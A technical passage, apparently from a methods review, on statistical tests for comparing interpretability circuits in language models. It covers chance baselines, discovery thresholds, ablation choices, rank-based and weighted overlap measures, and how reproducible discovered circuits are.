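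Circuits of heads and MLP blocks resemble the first case, because the models have few of these components and some are far more than 1.4 times as likely as others to be selected. Neuron circuits draw from much larger populations, but size alone doesn't make the test reliable. The simulation covered only moderate preferences, and a few neurons that enter nearly every circuit could produce an extremely small p-value.

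The fixed-total null can't assess the number of components common to every circuit, because it fixes every row total and these components are the rows whose totals equal the number of tasks. More generally, it fixes the average overlap among sets of circuits of any given size. It can still test whether three particular tasks share more components than other sets of three, which might reveal a mechanism common to those tasks but absent from the rest.

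### Pairs that involve the same task

Overlap figures for pairs of tasks are not independent. Six tasks form 15 pairs, and each task is in five of them. If one circuit contains unusually many recurring components, all five of its overlaps will be high. An ordinary t-test treats the 15 figures as independent, so it would make a difference between groups of pairs look more certain than it is.

A Mantel test avoids this problem by shuffling tasks instead of pairs. To test whether tasks in the same category have more similar circuits:

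1. Compute the overlap for every pair of tasks, and record whether the two tasks belong to the same category.
2. Subtract the average overlap between categories from the average overlap within them.
3. Shuffle the category labels among the tasks, leaving the circuits and their overlaps unchanged.
4. Recompute the difference, and repeat for many shuffles or for all possible ones.
5. Calculate the fraction of arrangements, including the original, whose difference is at least as large as the original one.

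The number of tasks limits how small the p-value can be. Six tasks divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect separation gives p = 0.1. Kisako and colleagues discuss four arithmetic tasks, four linguistic tasks and two that convert expressions between numerals and words. These ten tasks divide into groups of those sizes in 1,575 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0006.

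The Mantel test leaves the effect of recurring components in the average overlap, but those components affect pairs within and between categories alike. However, the test doesn't correct for differences in prompt format. If all the tasks in one category use the same kind of prompt, shuffling the labels can't show whether the category or the prompt format is responsible for the similarity.

Testing each pair of tasks separately requires a correction for the number of tests. Catalano and Mantegna use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by that number. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0011, and getting a p-value that small takes about 900 random tables. The correction still applies if a researcher reports only the pair with the largest overlap, because finding that pair involved comparing all 45.

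Repeating the analysis in several models adds less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Two of the five models in Li and Subramani's study are instruction-tuned versions of two others and start from the same trained weights. The study also uses the same six tasks for all five models, so agreement among them supports a claim about those tasks more strongly than a claim about tasks in general.

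## Discovery thresholds and measures that avoid them

Changing the discovery threshold can turn a complete overlap into an ordinary one even when the importance scores stay the same. The common threshold rules also produce circuits of different sizes, which leads to different overlaps.

### Rules for cutting off a circuit

The simplest rule keeps a fixed number or share of components. This gives all circuits the same size, K, so any pair can reach an IoU of 1. The square-root cut-off in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* is one such rule. However, the same K may not suit every task. If one task relies on 10 heads and another on 60, a cut-off of 30 adds 20 heads that barely matter to the first circuit and leaves out half of the second.

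*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares the average IoU of tasks in the same cognitive domain with that of tasks in different domains. The same-domain average is 5.4 times the cross-domain average with the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times with the top 5%. The paper suggests that a wider cut-off admits weaker, less specialised neurons, and adds that IoU must approach 1 as the sets grow to fill the network. The second effect is small at 5%, where uniform chance gives an IoU of only 0.026, unless the measured overlaps are also only a few per cent. The difference between the two averages is significant at every cut-off, so the threshold affects how large it is but not whether it exists.

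A second rule keeps the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness target, such as the 85% that Hanna and colleagues used. Circuit sizes then vary between tasks, which again limits how high IoU can be. The sizes are also sensitive to the target, because faithfulness rises quickly as the first edges are added but reaches 1 only after many less important ones. Raising a high target slightly can therefore add many edges. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* uses a related rule, a limit on the model's loss after ablation, and repeats one of its comparisons over a range of limits.

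The third rule, which Li and Subramani use, keeps components that appear in the circuits for at least a share P of the prompts. If each prompt's circuit has k components, the task's circuit can have at most k/P. With 40 heads per prompt and P = 50%, the task's circuit could have from 0 to 80 heads, depending on how consistent the prompts' circuits are.

Real circuits vary almost as widely. At P = 50%, EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks cover a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit, while neuron circuits cover 3.9%. Neuron coverage falls below 2% at P = 75% and is almost zero at 85%. In Llama-3.2-3B, each prompt's circuit has about 22,900 neurons, but only 916 recur often enough to be included in the addition circuit.

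Raising P can increase the overlap between tasks by removing task-specific components from their circuits. Suppose ten general-purpose heads appear on every prompt of two tasks, and each task also has 30 heads of its own that appear on 60% of its prompts. At P = 50%, the circuits have 40 heads each and an IoU of 10/70, or 0.14. At P = 75%, only the ten general-purpose heads remain, and the IoU is 1.

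### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

A faithfulness target looks more principled than an arbitrary K because it refers to what the circuit can do. But the measured faithfulness of a circuit depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
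- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which values to substitute
- whether to ablate every token position or only some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Seven earlier studies that they reviewed had each made a different combination of choices.

Miller and colleagues tested the effect on the best-known circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the heads outside it with average activations at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Recovery was lower when they substituted activations from individual corrupted prompts or ablated at every token position. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a substantially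 higher result than taking the percentage of the averages.

A method that stops at 85% would therefore return circuits of different sizes under these procedures, because it can reach the target with fewer components when the procedure scores a given circuit higher. A circuit with a high average score can also fit individual prompts poorly. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points in recovered logit difference, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

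The choice of ablation can also determine which components belong to a circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights compute the proportion of x's so far in a string. One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit if ablation sets it to zero, which destroys that information, but not if ablation substitutes its value from another input, which preserves it. Earlier researchers had found circuits by substitution but judged them against a reference based on zeroing, and their methods appeared to make mistakes. Once Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and adapted two of the three methods to work on edges, all three recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

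The ablation method affects measured overlap because many tasks need information that stays constant across their prompts, such as token positions or the fact that the next word should be a name. Zero ablation tends to include the components carrying this information in every circuit, while substituting activations from a similar prompt tends to leave them out. Two studies with the same 85% target could therefore report different amounts of sharing for the same tasks and model.

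### Circuits for continuing a sequence

In an early study of shared circuits, *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) examined how GPT-2 small continues numerals ("1 2 3"), number words and months. They started with the whole model and ablated components one at a time, from the last layer to the first and then back again. They removed a component permanently if the remaining circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's logit difference, their measure of faithfulness, and stopped when a sweep removed nothing. The three final circuits had a faithfulness of 80% to 81%.

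Lan and colleagues give no chance level for the overlap, but they list the heads in each circuit, so the uniform null is easy to apply:

| Pair of tasks | Heads in each circuit | Shared | Expected by chance | IoU | Kuncheva's index, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals and number words | 14 and 19 | 13 | 1.8 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Numerals and months | 14 and 13 | 8 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Number words and months | 19 and 13 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

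Even the smallest of these overlaps has a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The paper also lists the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, which can serve as a rough control. The IOI circuit shares two heads with the numerals circuit, four with the number words circuit and two with the months circuit, and the overlaps expected by chance are 2.5, 3.4 and 2.3. The sequence circuits share far more heads with each other than with the IOI circuit, although part of the difference may arise because researchers found the IOI circuit by a different method.

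All three tasks also use the same prompt templates, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March", with numerals or number words in place of the months. Head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1) belongs to all three circuits, but Lan and colleagues think it probably detects the template's repeated pattern rather than anything specific to sequences.

Whether a pruning method includes a head in a circuit can depend on what it has already removed. Ablating the same head lowers performance on numerals by only 4.6% in the full model but by 44.3% in the pruned circuit, perhaps because pruning removed the head's backups. Lan and colleagues report several slightly different circuits that perform similarly on the same task, though most of them contain the most important heads.

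In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the three circuits that Lan and colleagues found had 80 to 90 heads each, and 16 heads were common to all three. If each circuit's heads were chosen uniformly at random, about 0.6 heads would be common to all three on average. The common heads make up less than a fifth of each circuit, whereas in GPT-2 small the circuits had 13 to 19 heads each and shared eight. This doesn't show that the larger model shares less, because Lan and colleagues made only one pruning sweep on Llama-2-7B and used simpler prompts. Further sweeps might have removed heads that only one circuit contained.

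### Two rankings at several cut-offs

A small example separates the effect of the threshold from everything else. Suppose a model has 12 components, and a discovery method ranks them for two tasks, from most to least important:

- Task 1: a b c d e f g h i j k l
- Task 2: b a g h c i d j e k f l

The researcher keeps the top K components for each task. At K = 2, both circuits consist of a and b. At K = 4, they are {a, b, c, d} and {b, a, g, h}, which still share two components. The last column of the table gives the probability of sharing at least as many components under the uniform null.

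| K | Shared | IoU | Expected shared | Shared minus expected | 95th percentile of IoU by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.60 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 10.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

A researcher could report modest, fairly high or complete overlap from these rankings, depending on K. The rise in IoU from 0.33 at K = 4 to 0.60 at K = 8 is entirely due to circuit size, because the excess over chance, the p-value and Kuncheva's index (0.25) are the same at both values of K. The IoU of 1.00 at K = 11 means only that both rankings put component l last.

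### Overlap curves and the best cut-off

Plotting overlap against K shows whether a result depends on one cut-off. The plot also needs a chance band, the range that contains the overlap of most random pairs at each K, because the overlap expected by chance rises with K. In the example, the IoU curve lies above the 95th percentile only at K = 2. For real circuits, a band from shuffling within layers or from control tasks is more useful than one from the uniform null, because the uniform band is usually too low.

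*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* includes such a plot for circuits that three discovery methods found for the same task. It marks the 99th percentile of a permutation null, which is exactly zero at small K because very small random circuits almost never share an edge. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, two random circuits of up to 18 edges each have no edge in common more than 99% of the time. A single shared edge would then lie above the band, so the left end of such a curve can look impressive because of only one or two edges.

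Choosing the most favourable K after seeing the curve makes the p-value at that K too small. The best result in the example is p = 0.015 at K = 2, but random rankings also have a chance to do well at K = 3, K = 4 and so on. The correction applies the same search to random data:

1. Calculate the p-value at every K for the real rankings, and record the smallest.
2. Shuffle the component labels in one ranking.
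3. Repeat the calculation at every K and record the smallest p-value for the shuffled pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The corrected p-value is the fraction of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at or below the real one.

Twelve components are few enough to count all the orderings instead of sampling them, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.041. If the researcher had tried only K = 2, 4 and 8, it would be 0.019. A Bonferroni correction for the 11 cut-offs below 12 would give 0.17, but that correction is too strict because neighbouring cut-offs produce nearly the same circuits.

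This procedure is often called permuting the maximum, since the recorded statistic can also be the largest standardised excess over chance. Raw IoU won't work as the statistic because it equals 1 at K = 12 for any two rankings, so its maximum is always 1.

### Rank-biased overlap

Some measures compare the rankings directly. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) averages the overlap at every depth d, giving the top of the list the most weight:

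$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

A_d and B_d are the top d components for each task. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and larger values give more weight to components further down the rankings. At p = 0.9, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the weight.

RBO avoids a sharp cut-off, but choosing p still means choosing how far down the ranking to look. If agreement is counted as complete beyond the end of the list, RBO for the 12 components is 0.74 at p = 0.9 and 0.40 at p = 0.5. Random rankings would average 0.60 and 0.17. A few leading components can also dominate the score. Swapping a and b in one ranking would raise RBO at p = 0.5 from 0.40 to 0.90, although the top two would still be the same two components. If general-purpose components rank highest, RBO will be high for almost every pair of tasks.

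Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used RBO to compare rankings of attention heads as a prompt gained more worked examples of completing three-token patterns such as ABA or ABB. In Gemma 2 2B, rankings for adjacent numbers of examples had an RBO of 0.81 to 0.94 for two of the three groups of heads she studied. These values are far above both the reported random baseline of 0.12 and the average of about 0.05 that the formula gives for random orderings of the model's 208 heads. The reported baseline is probably higher because it comes from shorter lists or another version of the measure.

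In Qwen 3 4B, only one of the top five heads in one group stayed in the top five as examples were added, but four of the top ten stayed in the top ten. Wessel found that the leading heads had mostly changed places. A top-five comparison counts a head that drops from fifth to sixth place as lost, while rank-biased overlap (RBO) falls only slightly.

### Rank correlation over all components

Spearman's correlation uses every rank equally. If d_i is the difference between component i's two ranks, and there are no ties, then

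$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

For the 12 components, the correlation is significant (ρ = 0.64, p ≈ 0.02) even though the top-four and top-eight circuits overlap no more than expected by chance. The correlation measures similarity over the whole list.

Spearman's ρ compares full rankings, which is a problem when most of the ranked components are unimportant. Suppose only 40 of a model's 400 heads matter for either task. If both tasks rank those 40 heads first, in the same order, and the other 360 fall in random order, ρ averages only 0.27. ρ can also be high when the circuits don't overlap. Suppose the first task ranks one set of 40 heads first and another set of 40 next, and the second task swaps the two sets without changing the order within each set or the ranks of the other heads. The top-40 circuits then share no heads, but ρ is 0.99.

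Most of the heads in a ranking can fall below the significance threshold. In Wessel's study of Gemma 2 2B, a permutation test found that 29 of 208 heads were significant when the prompt contained ten examples. The order of the other 179 may be mostly noise, or it may reflect a consistent bias in the scores that is unrelated to either task.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), a study of a model with 66 billion parameters, used this measure to compare the importance of attention heads across tasks. Every pair of tasks had a significant positive correlation (p < 0.01), which the paper interprets as important and unimportant heads clustering together across tasks. Significance alone is weak evidence of how much the tasks share, because in a model with 4,000 heads, a correlation of 0.04 would reach that level.

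### Weighted Jaccard

The weighted Jaccard index uses the scores themselves. If x_i and y_i are the absolute scores of component i for the two tasks, each divided by its task's total, then

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \max(x_i, y_i)}$$

This measure equals ordinary IoU when the circuits are the same size, every component in a circuit has the same weight, and components outside it have zero weight. Low-scoring components contribute little, so they affect it less than they affect Spearman's correlation, and no cut-off is needed.

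However, one large score can determine the result. If one component has 60% of the total score for both tasks, and the remaining scores fall on entirely different components, J_w is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. By comparison, two 40-head circuits with one head in common have an IoU of 0.01. Scores based on output size are particularly risky because heads like those in the first layer of Gemma-3-27B would account for nearly all the weight.

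Unreliable score magnitudes are a more basic difficulty. In pilot experiments for their 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits by the summed differences between normalised edge scores and by cosine similarity. Both measures gave very similar values for all circuits, which they put down to inaccurate scores. Their result bears directly on weighted Jaccard. When absolute scores add up to 1 for each task, and D is the sum of the absolute differences between them,

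$$J_w = \frac{2-D}{2+D}$$

so the two measures contain the same information. Hanna and colleagues still regard a comparison of scored graphs as better in principle, because it would take account of how much each component matters and remove the need to fix a circuit size.

Ranks don't depend on accurate magnitudes, but they can still differ between methods. Li and Subramani found an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36 between the scores that EAP-IG and relevance patching gave to the same components on the same prompt.

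## Overlap between repeated discoveries of one task's circuit

Two runs of the same discovery method with the same cut-off can find different circuits for one task, because each run uses a limited sample of prompts. So even if a model handles two tasks identically, the circuits found for them will tend to have an IoU below 1. The overlap expected by chance is a lower reference point for comparing tasks, and the overlap between repeated discoveries of one task's circuit is an upper one. An IoU of 0.35 between two tasks indicates a large difference if repeated discoveries of each task's circuit have an IoU of 0.90, but almost none if they have an IoU of 0.38.

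### Split-half overlap

To measure split-half overlap, a researcher divides a task's prompts into two random halves, runs the whole discovery procedure on each half, and compares the two circuits. Averaging over several random divisions makes the result depend less on any one division.

Suppose that in the 400-head model, two halves of task A's data give circuits that share 25 of their 40 heads, and two halves of task B's data give circuits that share 12 of their 20. A circuit from half of A's data and one from half of B's data share 10 heads. The uniform null expects 4, 1 and 2 shared heads for these three comparisons. Subtracting the expected counts and dividing the overlap between tasks by the geometric mean of the two split-half overlaps gives

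$$\frac{s_{AB}-ab/N}{\sqrt{(s_{AA}-a^2/N)(s_{BB}-b^2/N)}} = \frac{10-2}{\sqrt{(25-4)(12-1)}} = 0.53$$

where s_AA and s_BB are the split-half counts and s_AB is the count between tasks.

Each head has some probability of entering A's circuit when a researcher draws a new sample of prompts, and another of entering B's. Dividing the phi coefficient between the tasks by the geometric mean of their split-half phi coefficients estimates the correlation between these two probabilities across heads. This is the standard way to correct a correlation for noisy measurements. Dividing the IoUs in the same way gives 0.45, but that number doesn't estimate the correlation, because the shared count affects both the numerator and the denominator of IoU.

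A task's split-half overlap can be lower than its overlap with another task, so it isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose A's circuit includes each of 20 heads 80% of the time, each of another 20 heads 60% of the time, and each of another 30 heads 40% of the time. Two discoveries of A's circuit then share 24.8 heads on average. If B's circuit always consists of the 40 heads most likely to be in A's, A and B share 28 on average. The average number of heads they share can't exceed the geometric mean of the two tasks' own split-half overlaps, which here is √(24.8 × 40) = 31.5.

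When tasks A and B use the same texts, A's circuit should come from one half of the texts and B's from the other. Otherwise both circuits reflect the same peculiarities of the sample, which can raise their overlap.

### Corrections for the amount of data

Circuits found on half the data are noisier than the full-data circuits that researchers usually report. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, estimates how much the correlation between two sets of scores would rise if each set used twice as much data. It assumes that each component's average score is a true value plus independent noise. If V is the variance of the true values across components and E is the variance of the noise, the correlation between two halves is r = V/(V + E). Doubling the data halves E, so the correlation becomes

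$$\frac{V}{V+E/2} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Researchers can apply the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r / (1 + r), to a correlation r between importance scores, but not to IoU. Replacing r with IoU gives 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which is the Dice coefficient of the same two half-data circuits, so it doesn't estimate the overlap that larger samples would give.

The effect of more data on IoU depends on how the scores are distributed near the discovery threshold. Suppose the scores of the 400 heads follow a normal distribution, each circuit keeps the top 40, and the scores from two halves of the data have a correlation of 0.5. The two circuits share about 13 heads, for an IoU of 0.19. With twice as much data, the correlation rises to 0.67 and the circuits share between 17 and 18 heads, for an IoU of 0.28. Applying the formula directly to the IoU of 0.19 would predict 0.32. If a wide gap separated the top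 40 heads from the rest, noise would rarely change the circuit, and IoU could be close to 1 even with half the data.

Researchers can avoid the need for a correction by comparing circuits found on half the data, both within and between tasks. They can also measure split-half overlap at several sample sizes to see whether it still rises as the sample grows.

### Bootstrap resampling

Bootstrap resampling draws as many prompts as the original data set contains, with replacement, so each new set includes about 63% of the original prompts, some more than once. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 such sets and repeated the entire discovery procedure on each. They did this for IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and measured stability as the average edge IoU over all pairs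 of circuits.

They trace the instability to differences between prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of patching every edge on every prompt, instead of approximating it as EAP does. Even these exact effects varied widely between prompts from the same distribution. Faster methods such as EAP-IG add approximation error, and the discovery threshold can then turn small changes in average scores into large changes in the circuit.

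Resampling measures only the noise from the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also varied the corrupted prompts, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the scoring method, and found that the circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of variation. A larger data set reduces sampling noise but not disagreement between methods. Li and Subramani, for example, found an IoU of 0.23 between two methods' circuits for the same task.

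The bootstrap can also make circuits look more reproducible than they are. Suppose no component has any true effect and all the scores are equally noisy. Scores from two halves of the data would then be uncorrelated, and the circuits would overlap only as much as expected by chance. Scores from two bootstrap sets would have a correlation of about 0.5, because both sets are drawn from the same sample and share its noise. In the example with normally distributed scores, that correlation produces 13 shared heads out of 40, compared with four by chance. Bootstrap overlap above chance therefore doesn't show that a circuit would reappear in new data.

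Improving the discovery method can raise the upper reference point. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares EAP-IG with a related method, CEAP, and finds that the average IoU between repeated circuits is at least as high for CEAP as for EAP-IG, though CEAP's circuits aren't consistently more faithful. The paper also points out that a method could be perfectly stable by returning the same circuit for every task. Such a method would give an IoU of 1 between tasks as well as within them, so reproducibility is informative only alongside a comparison with other tasks.

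### Split-half and cross-task overlap for text grading

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports both reference points for circuits that grade text. It covers five instruction-tuned models and five tasks: judging a sentence's grammar, whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity of two sentences, the quality of a response, and the sentiment of a review. The discovery method scores edges separately at each token position, and the study merges the positions before computing IoU.

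The paper's appendix on reliability gives split-half edge IoU for the top 100 edges, averaged over ten random divisions of the data. To make the models comparable, the study used the same number of prompt pairs for a given task in every model. That number ranged from 145 to 189 depending on the task, so each half contained fewer than 100 pairs.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Response quality | Sentiment |
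|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 61.7% | 75.2% | 43.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4% | – | 77.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% | 43.3% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.9% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 25.6% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33.6% | 30.7% | 58.9% | 28.7% | 34.3% |

Random sets of edges had an IoU of 0.5% to 6.8%, so every split-half figure is well above chance. The baseline drew only from edges that appeared in the traced circuits' data, which makes it somewhat stricter than drawing from the whole graph.

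The paper states that in Gemma-3-12B, split-half overlap at the top 200 edges meets or exceeds the overlap between tasks, and concludes that sampling noise does not produce the shared part of the circuits. The top-100 figures support the comparison for only some tasks. The paper reports 24% to 49% overlap between tasks. Split-half overlap is clearly above this range for entailment and similarity, within it for grammar, and near or below its lower end for response quality and sentiment. For those last two tasks, the circuits may overlap with other tasks' circuits about as much as with their own repeats. This could mean that the tasks use the same edges, or that there was too little data to identify task-specific ones.

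For sentiment, more data raised split-half IoU in Gemma-3-12B from 22.4% with 145 prompt pairs to 46.5% with 500. The paper's main text lists only 100 to 200 valid pairs for that task, so the figure of 500 is uncertain. If it is right, the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula would have predicted 50%, which is close to the observed value, but a single case can't justify using the formula for IoU.

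Circuits also vary with the wording of the prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits found after rewording the instructions for three of the tasks had an IoU of 67% to 75% with the originals at the top 200 edges, about the same as between circuits found on two halves of the data. When the field labels were renamed as well, for example from "Sentence" to "Input", the IoU fell to 42% to 56%, which approaches the overlap between different tasks. An upper reference point measured with a fixed template therefore overstates how reproducible a circuit is for the task in general.

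In Gemma-3-27B, edge IoU between the circuits found on the two halves of the data was low, but node IoU reached 65% for grammar and 67% for similarity. The paper attributes this to redundancy in the larger model, which can route the judgement through several equivalent sets of edges, so discovery on each half finds a different set. Noise in the ranking of edges among the same nodes would produce a similar pattern, so these figures can't confirm that explanation.

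### Different edges with the same function

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different edges imply different computations. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires copying a word from an earlier repeated sequence. The task stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a control set that followed natural frequencies. For each model and condition, they drew three new data sets and used ACDC to find a circuit on each. ACDC removes edges one at a time if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold.

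The three draws provide the upper reference point. The chance values below assume that both circuits contain the average share of edges for that model. The last column shows where the overlap between bands falls on a scale from chance to the overlap within a band.

| Model | IoU within a band | IoU between bands | IoU by chance | Position between chance and within-band IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
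| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 | 95% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 | 94% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 | 95% |

Most of the variation between circuits comes from repeating the discovery. In the largest model, circuits for different bands have an IoU of 0.366, but two circuits for the same band overlap only slightly more, so this IoU alone is not evidence that rare and common words have separate circuits. The band does affect which edges ACDC selects, because the differences between the two columns, 0.013 to 0.032, have confidence intervals that exclude zero.

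Only 1% to 2% of the edges that seemed specific to a band appeared in all three draws. Makou and colleagues also added each band's specific edges to the edges common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. The average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. If the edges served only one kind of word, they should have helped the other bands much less.

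A failure to find specialisation is persuasive only if the test could have found it. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In the six models where ablation showed the rules relied on different groups of components, their procedure found differences in both structure and function. The copying test could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, and it didn't examine specialisation by token position or among features inside a component.

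Researchers can find much lower overlaps if they search for them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) first found a circuit for a task in GPT-2 small, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. They required each circuit to perform the task with all other edges set to zero. Across nine tasks, the pairs had edge IoUs of 4.1% to 11.0%, and individual circuits had accuracies of 91% to 100%.

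These values estimate how different two working circuits can be, not how different two ordinary discoveries usually are. Without the penalty, circuits from different random starting points had edge IoUs of 18.5% to 26.4%. Even the penalised search didn't always reach the lowest value. In a series of 20 penalised runs for IOI, the first two circuits shared 213 of 1,654 edges, or 12.9%.

The two IOI circuits with an IoU of 4.1% contain 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96. That is more than seven standard deviations above the 46 edges that uniform draws would share on average (an IoU of 1.9%), although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. The overlap is this high even though the search was meant to reduce it.

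Node overlap in the same study looks far higher, at 49% to 93%, mainly because the circuits include so many nodes. For IOI, the two circuits contain 67.7% and 73.0% of the nodes. Random draws of those sizes would have a node IoU of about

$$\frac{0.677 \times 0.730}{0.677 + 0.730 - 0.677 \times 0.730} = 0.54$$

compared with the observed 0.64. The highest value, 93% for a task about completing Python documentation, has a chance level of 79%. Node IoU is thus a poor sign of similarity here, and edge IoU a poor sign of difference.

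Chen and colleagues also found that only 11 edges belonged to all 20 penalised IOI circuits, or 0.15% of the edges that appeared in at least one. This percentage isn't comparable with a pairwise IoU, because it tends to fall with each additional run. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20.

Those 11 edges still achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three of them achieved 86.7%. Removing the three from the IOI circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, about what guessing between two names would give. Circuits with little overall overlap can therefore share the few edges that matter most. But when Chen and colleagues separated IOI prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each order that included none of the three edges.

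### Variants of a task and mixed data sets

Edge overlap also barely distinguishes circuits that can replace each other from those that can't. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested 136 pairs of task variants across three models, using the top 5% of edges. It counts a transfer as successful if one variant's circuit is about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit.

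| Outcome | Pairs | Median edge IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| Transfer in one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Transfer in neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

All three medians are far above the chance level of 0.026. The lower median for pairs that fail in both directions is based on only seven pairs, four of them from IOI. Of all 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, in which the model recalls which object is in which box. The lower median could therefore partly reflect the mix of tasks.

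The study resamples the test prompts to estimate noise and counts a loss of faithfulness as a failure only if it exceeds the resulting margin. This covers uncertainty in measuring a circuit's faithfulness but not in discovering the circuit. Rediscovering each variant's circuit on new prompts would show how often a variant's own circuit fails by the same standard.

High overlap between repeated discoveries doesn't prove that a task has a single mechanism either. The same study combined equal numbers of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts and found one circuit for the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, while each single-task circuit scored 0.12 or less on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% belonged only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, 28% to both and 2% to neither. Two random halves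 of the mixed data would contain both kinds of prompt in similar proportions, so they could produce nearly identical circuits that each combine two mechanisms.

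## Whether overlap predicts that one circuit can serve another task

If two tasks rely on the same mechanism, the circuit for one should be able to perform the other. Researchers can test this by measuring the faithfulness of task A's circuit on task B's prompts. This cross-task faithfulness is a causal outcome, so they can check an overlap figure against it. It measures whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, while Li and Subramani's cross-task ablations test whether it is necessary.

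### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, starting with six tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, hypernymy, naming the country a capital belongs to, and completing sentences such as "The nurse said that" with a stereotyped pronoun. There would be no transfer for overlap to predict if none of these circuits worked on another task, so they added three tasks that they expected to share circuits with the first six: Greater-Than with prices, Greater-Than with number sequences, and naming a country's capital. For each task they used the smallest circuit that met their 85% target, and divided each cross-task result by the faithfulness of the target task's own circuit.

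Closely related tasks scored high on both measures. The three Greater-Than tasks had node IoUs of at least 0.6 and edge IoUs of about 0.4, while many other pairs had edge IoUs of 0.05 to 0.15. The Greater-Than circuits also worked well on each other's prompts, as did the circuits for the two tasks about capitals. The price and sequence circuits had 300 and 200 edges, so an edge IoU of 0.4 means they shared about 143, compared with 1.8 expected under the uniform null. Most unrelated pairs had cross-task faithfulness near zero.

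Cross-task faithfulness correlated with node IoU at 0.86 and with edge IoU at 0.83. Much of this correlation probably comes from the extremes, because four of the 36 pairs formed by the nine tasks are near-variants of each other and most of the other pairs show hardly any transfer.

Between these extremes, overlap predicted transfer poorly. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a country's capital had a node IoU of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.20 on hypernymy. Since IoU is the same in both directions, any prediction based on it alone must miss at least one of these values by 0.2 or more. The circuits for the price and sequence versions of Greater-Than had a only slightly higher node IoU, 0.64, but transferred well in both directions.

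Hanna and colleagues also tried recall because it can differ by direction. It showed that the large hypernymy circuit covers many others, but it overestimated the similarity of some pairs, such as hypernymy and Greater-Than. They concluded that very low and very high overlaps predict whether a circuit will transfer but moderate ones do not, and they recommended measuring faithfulness separately.

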